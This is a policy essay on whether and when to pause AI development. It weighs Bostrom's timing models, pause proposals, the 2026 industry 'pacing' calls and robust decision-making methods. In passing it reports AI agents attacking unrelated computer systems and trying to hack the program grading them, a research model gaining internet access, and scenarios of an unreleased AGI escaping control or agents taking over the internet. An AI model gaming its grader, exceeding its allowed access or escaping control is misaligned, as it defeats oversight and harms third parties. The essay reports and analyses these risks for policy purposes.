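Bostrom mostly describes catastrophe as the death of everyone, but he adds in footnote 21 that the risk could instead stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader objected that if a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth accepting for a life expectancy of 1,400 years, then so is the certain death of 97% of people, provided the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the second trade monstrous. Yet to someone who cares even slightly about the future, the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can rebuild.

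Bostrom answered that the 97% figure only shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. The simple model leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years, which his later models partly include. He also thinks killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if both have the same expected results.

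The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, launch in the basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32%. In the footnote's terms, that is like killing about a third of humanity so that the rest can live much longer.

The objection shows how much the argument depends on using life expectancy to measure success. An average can rise while most people lose everything, and most people would want a say before anyone took that gamble on their behalf. The objection doesn't reveal an error in the mathematics, however, and Bostrom is right that people may judge a deliberate killing differently from an accident.

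The same reader also objected, less successfully, that the launch would never come. The reader argued that each year the living would still have about 40 years left, so the model's recommended delay would stay the same. But that delay depends on the current risk, which falls while people wait. If the recommended delay is 9.4 years today, it will be 8.4 years next year.

### What if there is no burst of safety progress?

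Bostrom's pause is short because of the person-affecting view and late because of the burst of safety progress. Without that burst, he loses his reason for delaying the pause until AGI exists. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year both before and after AGI, the best wait under the simplified rule is about eight years in total, regardless of how many of those years come before AGI.

Bostrom argues for the burst of safety progress from the advantages of studying a real system, without measuring it. The evidence so far, such as OpenAI's experience with chain-of-thought monitoring, is mixed. Even if the burst is real, it could be hard to use. In a continuous takeoff, no clear moment separates the years before AGI from the years after, so developers may not know when the most valuable months have begun. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, but he expects the main considerations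 to still apply.

Better medicine would also weaken the case for a short pause, because fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom tests this by assuming that death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 a year once AGI exists but before anyone launches it. In the five-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. One reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine would justify a longer wait but noted that progress has so far been slow. He added that if AI short of AGI speeds up that progress, this is another reason to pause late.

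### The case for slowing down now

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reject building AGI first and making it safe afterwards. They argue that researchers can practise only on AI too weak to take over, but their methods must work the first time on AI that could. They want countries to agree to a treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. As Bostrom describes their position, the treaty would have no end date, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetic engineering might produce people clever enough to manage it.

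If failure is almost certain, Bostrom's models don't favour haste. With a 99% starting risk and no safety progress, the best choice even in his basic model is never to launch AGI. With safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice is to wait 35 years. Much of the disagreement over delay is therefore about how dangerous AGI is and how fast safety research can move, rather than how to weigh the two.

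Some supporters of a pause propose ending it when a condition is met rather than on a set date. One of them, replying to the forum version, expected a global pause to last until the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. The commenter also expected research on algorithms and more powerful hardware to stop.

People who want to slow down early have three main reasons not to rely on a late pause. One is that people may already have lost control by then. In Bostrom's models, AGI poses no danger until launch. But companies already use their best models internally, and some AI agents have acted outside their assigned tasks. Suppose an AGI held back from release has a 2% chance each month of escaping control, and launching it now would carry a 30% chance of disaster. Waiting a month then adds about 1.4 percentage points of risk (2% of the 70% chance of success).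 During the year when research cuts risk by 25%, a month of research removes only about 0.7 points, so the pause would do more harm than good. Waiting a month before AGI existed would not carry this danger.

Competition is another obstacle. Bostrom finds it unclear which company is ahead and thinks any lead is only a few months. In his five-year scenario, the best pause is 16 months if the starting risk is 50%, so a company with a four-month lead could complete only the first stage of the burst. That stage would still provide most of the reduction in risk, from 39% to 27%, and the other 12 months would lower it to 20%. So if the burst is as large as Bostrom assumes, even a short pause by one company is valuable, but a company that feared its rivals might not pause at all.

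Better safety methods can make this problem worse. Binder points out that a single developer may accept a larger gamble than is best for humanity. Suppose the developer would launch at any risk below 30%, while humanity would be better off waiting until the risk is 5%. If a published technique lowers the risk from 40% to 25%, the system is safer, but the total risk rises because the developer now launches instead of waiting.

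The last reason is that institutions take years to build. An international pause requires negotiated terms, trained inspectors and a way to deal with violations. The European Union's response to ChatGPT took 32 months, twice as long as the 16-month pause. Governments could start this work now without slowing AI down, but if AGI is a year or two away, they may not finish in time unless AI development slows.

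These reasons support an early slowdown only if it can avoid the same problems. Rivals can undermine a pause in 2027 as easily as one in 2030, and an early pause would start with even weaker institutions. The main advantage of starting early is that AI would be less dangerous while governments learned to enforce the pause.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, and some of them concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If campaigners warn of disaster and are ignored, but no disaster follows, later warnings lose credibility.

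A pause could also shift AI development to less careful companies, less cooperative countries or secret programmes. An exemption for national security would move it to the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less skilled work on alignment. Members of an international agreement might be tempted to cheat, and their accusations against each other might start conflicts.

Badly designed rules for a pause could keep companies busy with paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers, and strict rules could require surveillance that moves the world towards totalitarianism. The economy might suffer, and people might fight harder over the remaining resources. A pause would also delay more advanced AI that could protect people from existing threats, and a compute overhang could speed up AI progress once the pause ended. Campaigning for a pause might radicalise some supporters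 and lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

How likely these failures are depends on who pauses. Bostrom compares three cases.

| Who pauses | How it would end | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company, using up its lead | By itself, once a rival catches up | Too short if the lead is small |
| One government | By political decision | Bureaucracy, military AI, lasting longer than it should |
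| Many countries by agreement | By joint decision | Cheating if enforcement is weak, a permanent ban or global tyranny if it is strong |

He finds the first case relatively attractive because it needs no regulator. He also thinks a limited agreement is possible if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous AI is near. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

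A supporter of a pause answered the list point by point in the comments on the forum version. They argued that most of the items describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would have none of these effects. They said governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a world dictatorship, and large data centres are no harder to control today. They also argued that the economy can prosper without AGI because it doesn't depend on it. In their view, a pause in 2023 might have been too early, but one in 2026 would not be.

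The comparison with nuclear material is reasonable as long as training requires huge data centres. But people can only campaign for a pause or impose one, and either way it might fail. Bostrom's list helps in estimating the chance of failure, although he attaches no probabilities to it. Most of the items also apply to a pause after AGI exists, when the temptation to cheat would be greater. They are reasons to design any pause carefully, and only a few, such as losing credibility by acting too soon, favour waiting.

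### Would a pause ever end?

A brief pause could also turn into a permanent ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. By contrast, the 1974 ban on some DNA experiments gave way to guidelines within a year, because the biologists had rules they could agree on. If a pause on AI ends only when developers prove that superintelligence is safe, it may never end, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like.

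Bostrom describes two other ways people might keep postponing a launch. Decision-makers who intend to launch could hesitate at each new date, like a swimmer who hesitates every time they return to the edge of cold water. Or the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, with each new group making the same choice. He expects competition to prevent this unless one actor dominates or an international body controls the timing.

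For people alive today, the danger has to be fairly large to rule out a pause. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, an immediate launch gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. A permanent ban leaves people with 40. If the pause has a probability *q* of becoming permanent, it is still better than an immediate launch as long as

(1 − *q*) × 910 + *q* × 40 > 700,

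which holds when *q* is below 24%. The limit is lower when a pause has less to offer. With a starting risk of 20%, the same rate of progress and a wait of eight months, a 1% chance of a permanent ban is enough to make launching immediately the better choice.

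## Can anyone steer which scenario occurs?

Calculations of the best time to launch or pause assume that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom acknowledges in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he writes as if the world had a knob for setting the date. But nobody fully controls when AGI arrives, different people want different dates, and an attempt to reach the best date might produce a much worse one.

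Someone who wants to steer can try to change timelines, takeoff speed, or which companies and countries build the most capable AI. An action can change one of these with little or no effect on the others. New chip factories might bring AGI forward by two years without making takeoff any slower. A rule that developers must wait three months before using each new AI system to help build the next one might noticeably lengthen takeoff but hardly delay AGI. If thieves published a leading company's model, a dozen new developers could start competing overnight, although the best AI would be no more capable than before.

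### Who holds which lever?

| Lever | Who holds it | What it moves | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own pace | Executives, directors and large investors | Timelines and takeoff speed, within limits set by rivals | Companies paused or postponed work several times in 2026, but only for weeks |
| Release decisions | The company, and any government that can block a release | Mainly who takes part | DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 four months after its preview |
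| Chip supply and spending | Chip makers, investors, cloud companies and governments that control exports | Timelines and who takes part | Higher spending produced most of the growth in training compute. Export controls restrict China's chips, but its companies are only months behind |
| National law | Legislatures, regulators and courts | All three, within one country | Laws so far mostly require disclosure and testing, not a slower pace |
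| International agreement | Governments, above all those of the United States and China | All three, worldwide | Arms control treaties offer a precedent, but no agreement yet limits the pace of AI |

Release decisions affect timelines less than they may seem to, because a company can still use an unreleased model for research. They matter more to rivals, who can train their own models on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If a halt to American progress halved China's pace, a nine-month American lead would last 18 months. The effect would probably be smaller at first, since Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already available.

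Governments often change the pace of AI without trying to. Bostrom's examples include taxes on data centres, limits on chip exports and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers, each of which would slow AI somewhat.

International agreements have the widest reach, but the ones that are easiest to sign would affect takeoff least. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the most feasible agreement is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest of the three. Only the speed limit would directly lengthen takeoff. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

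### Hurrying alone and slowing down together

AGI arrives when the fastest developer builds it. Suppose three companies would finish in January, March and June 2029. If the first speeds up by four months, AGI arrives in September 2028 whatever the other two do. If it slows down by four months instead, the second company still finishes in March, so AGI is delayed by only two months. To delay it by four, the first two companies must both slow down.

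Actual leads are short. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. A company that slows down alone can delay AGI by no more than its lead, unless its rivals depend on its work or follow its example.

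Some companies may also think it would be dangerous to stop alone. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagined a developer who thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if their own company builds it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. On those estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But every company can believe that it is the careful one. If they all do, none of them slows down, and each gives the others a reason to hurry.

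Amodei partly concedes this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a leading company has the most power to spread good safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Since Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still influence others, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep some of its influence.

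### Can a company order a slow takeoff?

A company that hurries can be fairly confident of bringing AGI forward, but it cannot ensure that takeoff will be slow. Takeoff speed depends mostly on facts about the technology that executives don't choose, such as how much harder each improvement is than the last, how much compute experiments need and whether AI can take over all of the research. In Davidson's model, a company could lengthen takeoff by hurrying only if it took up a large share of the world's chips early, and even that added perhaps a year.

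Still, people can shift the odds of an outcome they don't control. Suppose society needs a takeoff of at least 15 months to prepare its defences, and that takeoff at full speed has a 30% chance of lasting four months, a 40% chance of lasting a year and a 30% chance of lasting four years. A measure that adds three months would make the one-year takeoff long enough, raising the chance of having enough time from 30% to 70%. The four-month takeoff would still be far too short, at seven months.

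A waiting period might add about that much. A company would have to wait a fixed time before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a law that would begin with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying out 14 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what each would achieve. The last column is approximate because it subtracts one median delay from the other.

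| Waiting period | Delay to AI that automates all AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Time added between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 1.5–3 months |

The delay can be longer than the waiting period because each new model starts helping with research late, and the lost time adds up across models. The figures for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

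Postponing one training run has a much smaller effect. In the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the later run can presumably start with better methods.

Cutting the compute that companies use for research would do more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use at most 15% of their compute to develop more capable AI, and the rest for customers and safety research. In its example of a company with no cap, developing more capable AI takes up 64%. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a cap slows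 progress immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long term. It favours using both if that is politically feasible.

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project, whose members want a much stronger slowdown, and they depend on its model of takeoff. But the direction of the effect is plausible even if the numbers are wrong, because if AI drives takeoff by improving AI, a rule that interrupts this process should lengthen takeoff. The measures that lengthen it are all forms of restraint. They give someone who wants a slow takeoff a reason to slow down once AI is doing much of the research, but no reason to hurry beforehand.

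### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Events in autumn 2026 tested whether company leaders can change the pace of AI development when they say publicly that they want to. Pressure had been building since July, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of the danger to humanity.

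On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

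Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought the time to slow down had now come, because current models are much more informative and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

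His plan has three parts, which need not happen in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part.

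*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

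David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that a slowdown would let adversaries who don't share these concerns catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were only an attempt to shape regulation in their favour or influence the election. Amodei had already accepted part of the point about adversaries, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China.

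A lead measured in months may understate how much room the United States has to slow down. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American developers used only 15% of their compute to make AI more capable and Chinese developers used 64% of theirs, the Americans would still devote about twice as much compute to it (9 × 15 = 135, compared with 1 × 64 = 64). The comparison is less favourable to the United States if China pools its compute in one project while American companies compete, or if export controls fail.

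Other critics thought Amodei asked for too little. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. He would have them resume only if China is determined to race, and then as slowly as they can without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what "pacing" meant or how to carry it out. That vagueness made the endorsements easier to give, because four leaders could support a slower pace without agreeing on how much slower it should be.

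### What followed

The first obstacle appeared within a week. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought OpenAI could begin without one. Competition law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down by itself, but a joint slowdown gains the most time, and fear of lawsuits makes it harder to arrange.

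According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

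These decisions show that a company can stop when its own tests or systems alarm it. They are weaker evidence that the public calls had any effect, because the August pause came before Amodei's essay and the September pause followed a specific incident.

The US government preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help verify a slowdown, but a government that wants companies to press ahead is unlikely to ask them to slow down.

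Diplomacy produced general promises and channels for discussion. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei applauded. After the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

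Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol later that month. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The company then raised $81 billion in its initial public offering.

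Anthropic's own slowdown came on 30 November, when Amodei announced the six-week postponement and the 14-day waiting period. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from developing and running its most advanced models to work such as alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work was not far enough along by January. This is the clearest case of a company acting on the September calls, which Anthropic itself had made.

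### Did the pace change?

Companies changed some of their plans, but there is no good evidence that AI progress as a whole slowed. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but if the AI Futures Project's estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's postponement gains days and its waiting period gains weeks, provided that rivals don't move ahead. Anthropic's share price rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much.

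A slowdown is hard to detect because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Release dates are a poor guide because the models that came out in November reflect months of earlier work, whether or not companies slowed down in October. A cancelled release doesn't show that research slowed either. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 but released GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of the date planned for GPT-6.1, and it could have used GPT-6.1 internally in the meantime.

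An announced pause can also coincide with a gap that would have occurred anyway. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished the initial training of one set of models and be moving on to the later stages as usual. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Outsiders could judge better if they knew the original training schedule, how the company used its chips during the six weeks and how many experiments it ran.

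Measuring the speed of progress directly would be better still, but current measurements are too imprecise to detect small changes. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace. A company that loses one month of progress in a year has slowed down by about 8%, far too little to show up in a range that wide. METR also finished its study before Anthropic announced its delay, so it cannot show whether the delay worked.

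Records of compute would reveal a large slowdown sooner. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would log what their chips do, publish the share of compute that goes to each kind of work and let an auditor check the figures. A fall from 64% to 15% would be obvious even with sizeable errors. In the supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that a determined company could cheat basic audits, but that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. Companies might also disguise capabilities research as safety research, so auditors would need a workable definition of each.

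Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking the share of AI research done by AI. They suggest that decision-makers reconsider any plan based on long timelines if that share passes 50%. A rising share alone would not prove that takeoff was speeding up, because companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its old rate. The most useful records are also inside the companies, but evaluators with employee-like access could see many of them. That access is therefore the part of Amodei's plan most likely to show whether the other parts are working.

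### Forecasts and preferences that change events

People can also influence the pace of AI by predicting it, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. A forecast of early AGI attracts money and skilled workers, which may bring AGI closer. It can also alarm regulators, who may then slow development. A forecast of distant AGI may discourage investors or make officials complacent.

Their main example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. He later revised this to every two years. The American chip industry's trade association used the trend as a baseline for its technology plans, so companies and governments could coordinate research and investment around the same expected dates. A maker of chip factory equipment, for example, could prepare for the chips its customers would want several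 years later. Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep up with it would fall behind its competitors.

Forecasts of AGI probably coordinate people less well than Moore's law did. Moore's law gave the chip industry a single measurable target, whereas forecasts of AGI range over decades and use different definitions. Even with that target, belief was not enough, because engineers still had to work out how to make each generation of chips. Expectations can bring AGI forward by attracting money and effort, but they have much less influence over how hard the next improvement will be. A widely believed forecast of short timelines and a slow takeoff could therefore help bring about the short timelines without making the slow takeoff more likely.

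Some forecasts become less likely to come true because people act on them. Amodei warned of a takeover of the internet to prevent one. If companies slow down and no takeover happens, critics may say he was wrong, even though the warning may have worked. Forecasters should therefore state how they assume people will respond.

A company that declares a preference for one scenario can change what its competitors do. When OpenAI wrote in 2023 that an early AGI with a slow takeoff seemed safest, it gave competitors a reason to expect that it would hurry. Suppose two companies both plan to build AGI in 2032. The first announces that an early AGI would be safer and moves its target to 2029, and the second moves its own target to keep up. In 2027 the first company learns that takeoff will probably be fast after all. It can return to its old schedule, but its rival has already raised the money, bought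 the chips and hired the staff for 2029. The world then has up to three years less to prepare for AGI, without getting a slower takeoff in return.

No one can say how much OpenAI's statement affected its rivals. ChatGPT's commercial success must have influenced them far more than a statement in a footnote did. But the risk is greater for a leading company, because competitors watch its plans closely and investors use them to judge how much to spend elsewhere.

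Rivals also have more reason to believe a company that says it will hurry than one that says it will slow down, because hurrying fits its commercial interests and a company that slows down could lose customers and its lead. This is why Sacks's challenge was fair, whatever his motives, and why Amodei considers embedded evaluators essential for verifying any promise to slow down. Until outsiders can check such a promise, a competitor has to decide whether to match it or use the time to catch up.

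## How can a strategy be judged when nobody agrees on the odds?

The usual way to choose between pushing on and slowing now is to estimate how likely each kind of takeoff is, work out how well each strategy would do in it, and pick the strategy with the best average result. That works only if the people deciding accept the estimates. When they don't, analysts in fields such as water supply and climate policy often start with a strategy, look for conditions under which it would fail, and ask whether those conditions are plausible enough to justify changing it.

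### Which parts of the question are deeply uncertain?

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which decision-makers do not know, or disagree about, how likely future events are or which model best predicts the results of their actions. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) also includes disagreement about which actions will be available and how good or bad their outcomes would be. A die roll is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone agrees on the odds.

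Some problems, including the takeoff question, are deeply uncertain in some parts but not in others. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that someone may be confident about a model's input data and still doubt the model itself.

| Part of the question | What people know | Deeply uncertain? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | Four- to sixfold a year since 2010 | No, at least for the next few years |
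| Length of software tasks that AI can complete | Doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster since | Not in the short run |
| When AGI will arrive | Forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century | Yes |
| How fast takeoff will be | Models depend on how much research AI can take over, which nobody has measured well | Yes |
| How hurrying or pausing would change takeoff | Forecasters disagree even about the direction | Yes |
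| What a delay is worth | The answer depends on whether future generations count | Yes, and more data would not settle it |

Sarma and colleagues give several reasons to think that a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the disagreement about AGI. Models based on compute start from measurable quantities, but they rely on an assumption that a given amount of compute would produce AGI. In one forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. Forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

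### Running the analysis backward

The best-known method for such problems is Robust Decision Making, which analysts at RAND developed around the turn of the century. It has four steps:

1. The people involved in the decision agree on a list of goals, possible strategies and uncertainties, and on a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
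3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which a strategy fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. The participants compare ways of repairing the strategy with what the repairs would cost. They then revise it and start again, or settle on it.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues describe how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It did not consider climate change. In 2007 RAND tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency carried out its projects. The agency counted the plan as a failure wherever the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200.

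Costs became high only when three things happened together: rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, the share that soaked into the ground decreased by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. Any one of these alone did little harm.

RAND then tested a version that began with the same projects but required the agency to compare projected supply with projected demand every five years, and to act if the gap had grown beyond a set size. This cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years. That version had 25 failures. A longer list of early projects would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

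These computer model results do not mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody knew whether the 200 futures were equally likely. The agency did not need to know that to learn from the model which combination of events to watch for and which repairs would help. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan.

The search in step 3 also simplifies. Helgeson describes a study of water demand elsewhere in California with 16 uncertain inputs. The search summarized the futures that ended in failure in two descriptions that used only three of those inputs. Together, the descriptions covered 75% of the failures, but almost 40% of the futures that fitted them were not failures. A water agency can accept a summary that misses a quarter of the failures, but if some failures are human extinction, someone has to examine the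 ones it missed.

### Plans that change course

The RAND method builds on the older assumption-based planning, which helped the US Army rethink its plans after the Cold War. Planners list everything a plan takes for granted and mark the load-bearing assumptions, which would make the plan fail if they were false. For each one that could plausibly turn out false, they look for an action that makes this less likely to happen, a hedge that limits the damage if it does, and a signpost, which is an observable event that would give early warning.

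Helgeson gives the example of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, whose managers wanted to add a runway while the future of air travel was unclear. Their plan assumed that KLM would keep its main base there, but the airline might move to Paris, so they could hedge by attracting other airlines. They could also monitor emissions from planes using the airport and raise landing fees for the dirtiest ones if emissions rose by more than 10%.

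Adaptive pathways extend this idea over decades. Planners map out several sequences of actions in advance, along with the points at which they would switch from one to another. The method suits problems such as London's flood defences. According to *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a wall along the Thames that is too low would leave historic areas open to flooding and one that is too high would waste billions of pounds, but climate models cannot reliably predict local conditions a century ahead. A pathway might start with a modest wall on foundations strong enough for a taller one, and raise the wall once the sea has risen by an agreed amount. If raising it takes ten years, the switching point must come at least ten years before the water would reach the top.

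This need for early warning is the main difficulty in using the method for AI. The Californian agency could check its figures every five years because water shortages develop slowly. Suppose a good measure of AI progress comes out every three months, governments need a year to agree on a response, and inspectors need another three months to start work. A warning sign must then appear 18 months before the danger. Kokotajlo's extrapolation from the summer of 2026 put an automated coder about 21 months away, and by December only about 16 months were left.

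Sarma and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend concrete triggers, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and think annual assessments would be too slow if AGI is only a few years away. They say the shortest timelines may leave too little time to adjust policy as evidence comes in, so governments should prepare for several scenarios at once. Signposts are still useful on those timelines, but only for responses that are ready before the sign appears.

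### What would sink the case for pushing on?

Pushing on relies on at least six assumptions. The table marks those that are load-bearing and gives a sign that each one is false.

| Assumption | Does pushing on fail without it? | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one | Yes | Dangerous abilities appear gradually, but companies and governments still do nothing about them |
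| Hurrying makes takeoff slower | Yes | AI speeds up research sharply while developers still have many more chips to bring in |
| A month during takeoff is worth several months before it | Yes | Safety methods become less reliable as models improve |
| Leading companies will use the extra months for safety | Yes | Companies keep scaling up after their own tests reveal serious problems |
| Only a few companies will be near the front | Not by itself, but coordination becomes harder | Rivals match each new model sooner than the last |
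| Waiting would build up a compute overhang | Not if hurrying slows takeoff in some other way | Companies buy fewer chips when they cannot use them for larger training runs |

Some of these signs are partly visible. By METR's and Epoch AI's estimates, AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and the largest developers still have many more chips to bring in. That counts against the assumption that hurrying slows takeoff. OpenAI has become less confident that it can read its models' reasoning, which counts against the value of later months, although the company also says its safety research has improved along with its models. The assumption about leading companies looks more plausible than it did in 2023 because OpenAI cancelled a release and Anthropic postponed a training run, but these steps gained only weeks.

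The assumption that hurrying slows takeoff is the hardest to monitor. Even a fast takeoff might have been faster after a delay, so seeing one would not prove that hurrying failed to slow it. Comparing the two cases requires a model, so the table uses an indirect sign, which is whether there is still room for the rapid growth in compute that hurrying was supposed to use up.

A small version of the RAND procedure shows how the assumptions combine. Suppose hurrying brings AGI forward by 24 months. It might shorten takeoff by three months, leave it unchanged, or lengthen it by 6 or 12 months. A month during takeoff might do as much good as *k* months before it, where *k* is 1.5, 3, 6 or 12. These assumptions give 16 possible futures, and hurrying is worthwhile in those where the number of months added to takeoff, multiplied by *k*, is more than 24.

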